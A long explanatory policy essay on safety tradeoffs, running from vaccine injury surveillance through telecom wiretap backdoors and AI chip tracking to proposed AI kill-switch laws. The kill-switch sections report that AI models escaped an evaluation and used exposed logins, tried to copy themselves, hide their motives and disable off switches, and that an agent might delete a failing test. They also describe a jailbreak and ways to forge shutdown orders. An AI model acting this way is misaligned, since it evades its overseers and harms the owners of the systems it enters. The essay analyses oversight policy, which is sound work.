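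Researchers can study only people who became ill and check whether their illness began unusually often in the weeks after vaccination. This compares each patient's risk in those weeks with their own risk at other times. A seven-country European study of the 2009 swine flu vaccines, *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, used this method with 303 patients. At first the vaccines appeared to multiply the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome by 3.5. The figure fell to 1.9 after the researchers adjusted for the time of year and for doctors' reluctance to vaccinate people who had already had the syndrome.

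An agency can also estimate how many cases to expect before a campaign begins. Deeks, Lim and colleagues did so for Ontario's 2009 flu campaign in *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario* (2011). With that figure, officials can tell whether the first few reports are alarming or what chance would produce.

A vaccine's rare harms have to be weighed against its benefits. At one case in 10,000, giving RotaShield to every American infant would have caused about 400 obstructions a year. Trials suggested that the vaccine prevented 70% to 90% of severe rotavirus disease, so on a rough estimate it would have prevented about 100 or more hospital stays for each obstruction it caused. The case for keeping it was much stronger in poor countries. Before vaccination, rotavirus killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year worldwide, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens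 and allergens in vaccination approaches*. Safer vaccines did not reach the market until 2006, partly because manufacturers had to run very large safety trials. *Childhood Intussusception* puts their risk at one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants, compared with about ten for RotaShield. Withdrawing RotaShield protected American infants from a real danger, but the delay before safer vaccines arrived probably led to many more deaths in other countries.

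### Protecting other people

A vaccine that stops people from passing on an infection also protects those they would have infected, whereas an airbag protects almost nobody except the person sitting behind it. Other people's vaccination can therefore protect babies too young for the vaccine and patients whose immune systems do not respond to it. If each infected person would infect five others in a population with no immunity, each will infect only one on average when 80% of people are immune. Above 80%, outbreaks shrink and die out.

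A person who refuses vaccination puts others in danger, which gives lawmakers a reason to compel it that they do not have for airbags. The US Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination in 1905, in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*. Advice alone may not be enough, because when a disease is rare, a family can avoid the vaccine's small risk and still benefit from everyone else's immunity. If many families do so, the disease comes back.

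Requiring a vaccine to protect other people is justified only to the extent that the vaccine reduces transmission. Tetanus does not spread between people, so a tetanus requirement needs a different justification. Inactivated polio vaccine is less effective than oral vaccine at stopping the virus from multiplying in the gut. When the United States switched to it, the community lost some protection but vaccination became safer for the child. The loss was acceptable because wild poliovirus was no longer spreading in the country. Both the Cutter vaccine and the oral vaccine also paralysed people who had not taken them.

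### American surveillance and requirements in 2026

On October 8, 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced changes to how it investigates vaccine injuries. It opened a clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination, proposed paying doctors to file VAERS reports, and said that electronic health records would have to capture such problems. It is also making VAERS easier to use from a phone. An HHS spokesperson had earlier said that VAERS and the Vaccine Safety Datalink were "designed to fail", according to KFF Health News' *What RFK Jr. Isn’t Talking About*. In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the physician Jake Scott welcomes easier reporting but objects that the clinic and the payments will increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not real injuries increase, because neither involves checking whether the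 vaccine caused the problem. More reports would help only if enough researchers followed them up with the kind of comparison that confirmed the RotaShield risk.

Federal advice on vaccines is in dispute. In January 2026 the CDC's acting director approved a new childhood schedule without the usual ACIP vote. The schedule stopped recommending rotavirus and flu vaccines for all children and left the decision to each family and its doctor. A federal court suspended the schedule in March and the government appealed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026). In May President Trump told agencies to treat the proposed changes as a guide. In August KFF judged in *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) that a further executive order would have little immediate effect, partly because states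 increasingly set their own policies.

States still set their own school vaccine requirements. In August Florida's health department proposed dropping its requirements for hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterial infection that can cause meningitis. In October *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates* (Pedersen, 2026) reported that a legal petition had held up the plan. The proposal would also widen religious exemptions to cover moral and ethical beliefs and, according to CBS News' *Florida continues push to repeal four required vaccines for public, private schools*, let parents keep their children's records out of the state vaccine database. Nationally, a record 3.6% of children starting kindergarten in the 2024–25 school year had an exemption from at least one required vaccine, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS revives childhood vaccine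 task force*.

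## What happens when the law requires built-in access to networks, devices and AI chips?

Built-in access, which critics call a backdoor, is a way into a product or network that its designers include so that an authority can use it. The target risk is crime or espionage that the authorities could not otherwise investigate, and the countervailing risk is that someone else gets in the same way. Airbags and vaccines injure people at fairly steady rates, so researchers can use one year's injuries to forecast the next year's. That method is less reliable for built-in access because people deliberately search it for weaknesses.

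### How a telephone switch copies a call

A switch is the computer that connects one caller to another. In a digital network, it receives each person's voice as a stream of data and sends it out on the other person's line. When police bring a court order, a telephone company employee enters the target's number into a management system, which starts a tap on the switch. Whenever that number makes or receives a call, the switch also sends a copy of both voices to the police on a separate line, with a record of who called whom and when. The callers notice nothing, and most of the company's staff can't see the tap either, because a leak could ruin an investigation.

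An intruder who takes over a network's built-in wiretapping function gets a ready-made spying tool. It can pick one person's calls out of millions, copy them secretly and keep the copying out of ordinary records. A foreign intelligence service can also steal the list of tapped numbers to learn which of its agents the police have noticed.

Past failures are a poor guide to how often attackers will break in through built-in access. If a network has gone ten years without a known break-in, its security may be good, nobody may have tried, or an intruder may be inside it now. A method that works on one switch will often work on every other switch of the same model, so the number of break-ins can jump quickly from zero to hundreds. Attackers choose their targets by value, so a useful estimate has to start from what an attacker would gain and how much work the attack would take.

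### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. The chip was voluntary for private buyers, but officials hoped that government purchases would make it the standard.

Each chip had a permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it, so that neither could decrypt a call alone. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the key for that call (encrypted with the chip's permanent key), the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was right.

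Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that the 16-bit checksum was too short. It has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 will pass. At roughly 38 milliseconds per attempt, a user would need about 42 minutes on average to find a fake block that the other chip accepted. The chip would then fully encrypt the call, and the police would find nothing usable in the access field.

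The flaw Blaze found let a determined criminal keep the encryption and disable the government's access, though it did not let outsiders listen to anyone. The government still held the keys of everyone who followed the rules. The delay made the trick awkward for ordinary calls, but few people wanted the chip, and the government had given up on it by 1996.

### The US wiretap law

In October 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which made built-in access compulsory for telephone companies. Carriers must be able to isolate a customer's calls and deliver them to an agency with legal authority to receive them. The law sets a performance standard and bars agencies from dictating a particular design. It also requires an employee of the carrier to take part in activating any tap on the carrier's premises. Carriers need not decrypt what customers have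 encrypted for themselves. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the law's requirements to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

These limits were sensible, but they did not ensure that manufacturers built the function securely. Susan Landau, who studies surveillance and security, has reported that the National Security Agency tested CALEA-compliant switches intended for the Defense Department and found security problems in every one. The tests did not show that anyone had exploited these problems.

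### Athens, 2004 and 2005

Intruders exploited a built-in tapping function at Vodafone Greece. Ericsson, the Swedish company that made the carrier's switches, included tapping in its software because many countries require carriers to have it. Vodafone Greece had not bought the accompanying management system, but *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reports that a software upgrade in 2003 put the tapping function on its switches.

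Around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004, intruders planted software on four of the switches and used it to turn the function on. They tapped more than 100 people, including the prime minister, the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, and the mayor of Athens. The switches sent copies of the calls to 14 prepaid mobile phones. The software hid itself from the engineers' routine checks. Without the management system, Vodafone also had no list of authorised taps to compare with the taps running on the switches.

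The intruders gave themselves away in January 2005, when an update to their software stopped some customers' text messages from arriving. Ericsson traced the fault and found the planted code in March. Vodafone removed it at once, which warned the intruders and made them much harder to trace. Vodafone also lost access logs that might have helped the investigation. Greece's communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million in 2006.

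Investigators established how the tapping worked and whose phones were tapped. Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant in 2015 for a man they identified as a former CIA official, but no court has established who ran the operation. The case shows why dormant functions are a particular risk, because Vodafone had never used this one and so its staff had little reason to watch it.

### Salt Typhoon

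In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American carriers and reached systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed much of this and said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance. By the end of December the White House had counted nine affected carriers.

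The public evidence does not prove that CALEA let the Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon in, though people often cite the hack as proof that it did. In August 2025 a joint advisory from the United States and its allies reported that the hackers had mainly exploited known flaws in routers and similar equipment. A White House official had earlier said that at one carrier, a single administrator's account controlled more than 100,000 routers. Hackers with that kind of access could have stolen call records whether or not the law required a tapping function. Wiener's test counts only the increase in risk, so CALEA's share of the harm is what the hackers gained from the wiretap systems. That could still be serious, since it may have included the names of people whom American investigators suspected of spying for China.

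In December 2024 CISA advised officials and other likely targets to use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. The FBI had spent a decade warning that such encryption kept evidence from investigators. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It reversed that ruling in November 2025, after a change of administration, but carriers still had a duty to provide access. The FCC had concluded that it had misread the law and that carriers were already improving their security.

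### Britain's order to Apple

The United Kingdom sought access to stored data instead of calls. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to comply with future warrants. The company must not reveal that the notice exists. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one in January. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that end-to-end encrypts most of what a customer stores in iCloud, including backups, so that even Apple cannot read it. According to the newspaper's sources, the demand covered users worldwide.

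Instead of building the access, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain on February 21 and told existing users they would have to turn it off. It also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which rejected the government's request to keep even the basic details of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, this time limited to British users. Apple was still withholding the setting from new customers in Britain.

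No public evidence shows that an intruder has exploited any access created by this order. The order's visible effect is that British customers lost a protection. Apple holds the keys to their ordinary backups and can open those backups in response to a warrant, but a thief who obtained the keys could open them too.

### The dispute over exceptional access

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2015) makes the best-known case against laws requiring built-in access. Its 15 authors, including Blaze and Landau, had designed or broken many of the security systems in use.

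One argument against guaranteed access is that it would undo some of the best protections engineers have. Many messaging systems use a fresh key for each conversation and then destroy it, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last month's messages. If police must be able to read those messages later, someone has to keep a key that opens them.

The paper also warns that every added function can interact with the rest of a system in ways nobody predicted, and that secrecy makes an access function harder for outsiders to test. The company or agency that holds the keys would become an attractive target. If a company can open messages for the FBI, other governments, such as China's or Russia's, can demand the same as a condition of doing business in their countries.

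Police and prosecutors reply that these warnings leave out the victims of unsolved crimes. The Manhattan District Attorney reported in November 2015 that Apple's encryption had blocked about 111 judge-approved searches of iPhones in roughly a year, in cases that included homicide and child sexual abuse. In 2019 the US Attorney General, William Barr, argued that a small loss of security could be worth a large gain in public safety. As an illustration, he asked whether it was reasonable to sacrifice a great deal to raise protection from 99% of foreseeable threats to 99.5%. Companies already accept some security risk for their own convenience, for example by keeping the keys that let them install new software on every customer's phone.

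In 2018, two British intelligence officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, proposed a more specific method, in which a messaging company would secretly add an investigator to a suspect's conversation as an extra participant, without weakening the encryption or storing anyone's keys. This answers the objection about destroyed keys, at least for future messages. But the company would have to suppress the notice that someone had joined, so users could no longer trust the app to tell them who was in a conversation. An attacker who gained control of this function could also join unseen.

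The amount of evidence lost to encryption is hard to measure. The FBI claimed that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 devices in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. A locked phone may also contain nothing that matters, or the police may find the same evidence elsewhere. But the content of messages can clearly be very valuable. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and by June 2023 Europol had counted more than 6,500 arrests that followed. The police did this without a law requiring built-in access, but hacking is expensive and will not work in every case.

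Barr's comparison depends on two percentages that nobody knows when the attacker is intelligent. The danger also varies with the design. A mechanism that requires physical access to a phone exposes phones one at a time, unless its master keys leak to people who can also get hold of the phones, while one that works over a network can expose every user at once.

### Checking where AI chips are

American legislators now want a more limited kind of access to the chips that train and run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an October interview from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from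 the schemes that investigators caught. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at any of these sales.

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to make such diversion easier to detect. According to wtfvote.us' tracking page *Chip Security Act* (2025), Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, which could mean inspecting sites or having the chip answer a signal. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a self-described non-expert, points out that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections.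 A company that knew when inspectors were coming could hide the evidence.

Ping-based location verification is a signal-based check that uses a message's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers using a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 100 × t kilometres away. A reply to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres, which rules out China. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a smuggler cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the check reveals neither the chip's exact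 position nor the data it is processing.

CSET's researchers judged five kinds of location check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, still told Tavenner that pings had serious limitations and that inspections would be a useful supplement. He expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

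Like the Clipper chip, a location check can fail in a way that harms only the people relying on it. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key. A smuggler could then have another machine answer the check from the approved site. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, which worked up to 100% of the time in small tests. Even a perfect check would not reveal who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

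The direct harm from location reporting looks modest. Stolen location data could help someone map a rival's computing capacity, but only roughly. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. An honest company that fails the check because its connection is slow may face an inspection or a delayed order, but its chips keep running. The reporting software is a bigger worry if it has wide permissions inside a data centre, because an attacker could use it to break in.

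The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it and two related export bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his endorsement was the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

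In March, the industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that the company, the largest maker of AI chips, could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but on November 30 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its tracking software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software tracks chips using signal delay and data from the servers, and already covers more than 100,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*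 (2026). Nvidia did not say when the new rule would take effect.

### Switching chips off from a distance

Remote disabling is a much more dangerous power, because a mistake or an attack can stop the chips' work. A chip might stop when it receives a signed command, or it might run only while someone keeps renewing its licence, as in the Center for a New American Security's proposal.

With a stop command, an attacker who stole the signing key could shut down every chip that accepted it. With renewable licences, the attacker would not even need the key. Blocking the renewals would be enough, and so would an ordinary fault that kept the licensing server offline for too long. Longer licences would give operators more time to fix such a fault, but they would also let a smuggled chip run for longer. (The AI Kill Switch Act concerns a different power, which its developers would exercise over their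 own AI systems.)

Some methods of checking location can also restrict where a chip works, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes. With this restriction, called geofencing, an error in the location check would cause an outage. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill of that name, says the bill forbids kill switches. However, the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add one, and a later law could require it. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he planned to introduce a bill in the new year that would require an advanced chip to have a verified licence before it could connect.

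Nvidia's August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and hostile governments, and cited the Clipper chip as a precedent. The Athens case is a better one, because intruders there took over a function that its owner was not using, while the flaw Blaze found in Clipper only let users escape surveillance. The post accepted tools that customers choose and control, such as software that finds a lost phone. Nvidia's new tracking rule does not create a kill switch, but it goes beyond such tools because cloud companies must accept it.

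Nvidia published the post days after China's internet regulator had summoned it over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. According to the passage quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said unnamed American AI experts had "revealed that Nvidia's computing chips have location tracking" and can be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claim, and the regulator published no technical evidence. China also had its own reasons to steer buyers towards domestic chips.

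Suspicion alone can reduce sales, though. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the more buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more room foreign competitors will have, even if their products are no better. The Center for AI Safety expects location checks to have the opposite effect, because officials can safely approve more exports if they can tell where chips end up. That is plausible for a check that only reports a rough location, but much less so for remote disabling, since a foreign buyer would have to accept that a decision in Washington or a stolen key could shut down its data centre.

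## When does a compulsory AI kill switch create new ways to fail?

A company that runs an AI model on servers it controls can usually turn the model off already. Anthropic did so on a Friday evening in June 2026, within hours of receiving a government letter. A law requiring a shutdown capability may therefore require few technical changes from such a company. The law has a bigger effect if it also lets an official order a shutdown and fines a company that hesitates. Those powers make timely shutdowns of dangerous systems more likely, but also shutdowns of harmless ones.

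### Places to stop an AI system

Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control at a given point the "intervention owner". That owner changes from one level to the next.

| Where the stop happens | Who usually controls it | A narrow stop | A broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect thousands |
| Data centre | Its operator, often a cloud company | Cut power to one row of servers | Close the building |
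| Network | Internet and cloud providers | Block one address | Block many addresses |
| Model service | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Switch off one feature | Stop the model for everyone |
| Account | The developer, or a business that built an app on the model | End one session | Suspend a whole company |

Broad stops disrupt more unrelated users because customers share equipment. A provider typically runs many customers' requests on the same chips at once, and a data centre may hold several companies' models along with ordinary websites and business records. Suspending one account leaves other customers' services running, but if the account belongs to a software company, that company's users lose the service too.

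A narrow stop works only if someone knows exactly what to stop. A criminal who loses one account can open another, and an agent may be using logins that belong to other people. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the models operated unchecked on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to reach at least four publicly available services. Only the owners of those services could block the logins. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the models, but only once someone there recognised the emergency.

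Feldgoise and colleagues add that someone has to check whether a stop has worked. According to Semafor, developers have caught models trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable an off switch. Stopping the original model would not stop a copy running on somebody else's computer. Salesforce's commercial stop control, which Axios described, works by blocking an agent's credentials. Salesforce says it works even against an agent that tries to evade it, but it can protect only the systems that check those credentials.

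*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on powerful AI, warns that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. This delay is one of the better arguments for giving a public authority the power to order a stop.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill that Lieu and Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives concerns the controls that a developer normally has over its model service and accounts. It would cover only companies that offer a system to others and meet the $100 million computing and $500 million revenue thresholds. The revenue test counts what the company and its affiliates earned from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer such systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.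 The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year, so the thresholds could soon change.

The revenue test may leave a gap. If regulators applied it to each model separately, the law would not cover a new model until at least the year after its release, because the model would have no revenue from the previous year. Anthropic's Fable 5, one of the two models the government took offline in June, had been on the market for three days. Regulators could instead count all of a company's large models as one technology. The sponsors probably intend this, but the wording is ambiguous.

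A covered company would have to maintain four abilities: stopping inference, cutting off users, suspending accounts and shutting down. The ability to suspend accounts must cover any account that either the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's own terms of service. The clause requires only the ability to suspend these accounts, but it gives officials a part in identifying risky customers.

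When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider graduated responses, beginning with slowing the system or disabling one capability. The Secretary does not have to require them, so the final rules might contain no intermediate steps.

The Secretary could order a company to act after a "covered incident". One kind is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The other kinds need not involve any damage:

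- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown control;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The last of these is very broad if read literally. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. A shutdown would be an absurd response, and the bill guards against it by requiring action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Much of the protection against needless shutdowns therefore depends on how one official interprets "proportionate".

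The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent. The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and officials would then check this by audit, inspection or other means. The Secretary would also report to Congress on the incident and the reasons for the order.

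A company that thinks the order is a mistake would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken shutdown could last a week before the company got its first answer. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. There is a good reason for an appeal not to suspend the order automatically, since a company could then delay an urgent shutdown just by filing one. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a mistaken one could stay in force until an official or a judge lifted it.

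Breaking the rules on emergency orders could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and breaking its other duties up to $2 million a day. The bill contains no penalty for stopping too much. A company unsure how far an order reaches therefore has a reason to shut down more than it needs to. (Whether customers could sue a company for obeying an order is a separate question of liability.)

The bill does surprisingly little to ensure that the shutdown capability works. Officials would verify that a company had carried out an order, but the bill does not require a test beforehand. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. The bill also does not require the control to be separate from the system it stops. The critics in the Washington Examiner imagine a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks its operators out. A shutdown control that depended on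 those passwords would fail too. The company would then need help from a cloud or network provider, and the bill's emergency orders could bind that provider only if it was also a covered company.

### Does the bill require a backdoor?

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would send an order to the developer, whose own staff would operate the controls. The government would get no password, key or connection to the developer's machines, so someone who broke into the Department of Homeland Security could not directly stop a model from there. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* nevertheless calls the proposed switches "a backdoor" and says they would make American AI agents weak by design.

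The charge is wrong according to the bill's wording. The comparison with Clipper is also weaker than the piece suggests, because the flaw Blaze found let users block government access but did not give outsiders access. The piece does concede that Clipper threatened the privacy of calls, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service.

The availability problem exists no matter who holds the control, because a hacker or an angry employee could seize it and take a widely used model offline, along with everything that depends on it. By Wiener's test, though, only the increase in that risk counts against the mandate, and companies that host their own models can already stop them. The increase depends on what the rules lead companies to build. A procedure in which two senior engineers shut servers down in stages gives attackers little new to exploit, but a single command that stops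 every data centre within seconds would be much more dangerous if misused. If every developer built that command to the same published standard, one flaw could expose all of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

An attacker might be able to cause a shutdown without breaking in, by forging a shutdown order. The risk of a $20 million daily penalty would discourage the company receiving it from taking long to check it, and the bill does not specify how to confirm that an order is genuine. An attacker could also try to provoke a real order by manipulating a public model into behaviour that qualifies as a covered incident. Both attacks are hypothetical, but a mandate would give attackers more to gain from them.

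### What the testing exclusion leaves uncovered

The break-in at Hugging Face helped inspire the bill, but the bill might not have applied to it. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it also involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

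Some exclusion makes sense because developers deliberately test whether a model will sabotage a shutdown or hide from a monitor. If every time a model did so in a sealed laboratory counted as an incident, companies would flood the government with reports or, worse, run fewer tests.

The exclusion is hard to apply when a model escapes from a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when OpenAI's models left their test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". OpenAI could answer that the models were still taking part in "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. If OpenAI won, it would have no duty under the bill to report the escape within 15 days, and the Secretary could not order a stop, so the bill would give no added protection to the people whose computers the models had entered.

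### California's recommendations

On November 18, 2026, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which its Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from four outside experts. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a kill switch requirement in 2024, then revived the idea in a September 2026 order (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's advice that companies develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The news site Lost Coast Outpost (2026), in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, adds that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself.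 Developers of large systems would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, rather than the 15 days state rules now allow, and demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency.

These ideas are stronger than the federal bill in two respects. A demonstration can reveal a broken control before anyone needs it. The recommended independent checks cover training and development as well as deployment, so they could apply to a model that a company is still testing. The governor's office cites escapes from test environments as one of its main reasons for acting.

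The weakness is in how these measures define their triggers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that California's "emergency" is a matter of judgment. It finds the same problem in the SAFE AI Act, a bill that three members of Congress outlined on November 19, which would let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The AI Kill Switch Act's list of incidents is too broad in places, but a company and a judge could at least argue about whether a listed incident had happened.

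None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Otherwise, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Senate had blocked a similar bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, in September. California's legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law."

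### The shutdown of June 2026

The closest thing to a real test of an AI shutdown order came under export-control law, which was written for other purposes. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, so customers had no notice period in which to move their work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

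Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so everyone lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DW reported that Fable 5 had been open to the public since June 9, while Mythos 5 went mostly to vetted organisations. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

The government explained little in public at the time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter without specific details of the security concern. The company understood from officials that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said other companies' public models could do the same, and that defenders did such work every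 day. If that is right, the order took a useful tool away from defenders and did little to stop attackers. But this account comes from the company that lost the sales, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic, which had received permission to partly restore Mythos 5 a few days earlier, began restoring access on July 1. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that the company agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government. The shutdown may therefore have improved safety somewhat, though it is hard to say how much,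 or whether talks alone would have achieved the same.

There is little documented harm. Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses might lose service if they had built Fable 5 into their sales, coding or customer systems, even if all their staff were American. It did not report an injury or estimate what customers lost. The damage was probably limited because customers had had the models for only three days and could fall back on older ones. The June experience is a poor guide to the worst case, because the same order against a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year could do far more harm.

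The order also raised suspicions about the government's motive. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was legal warfare against the company or extreme hawkishness on national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by presenting its product as a weapon so often that the government believed it.

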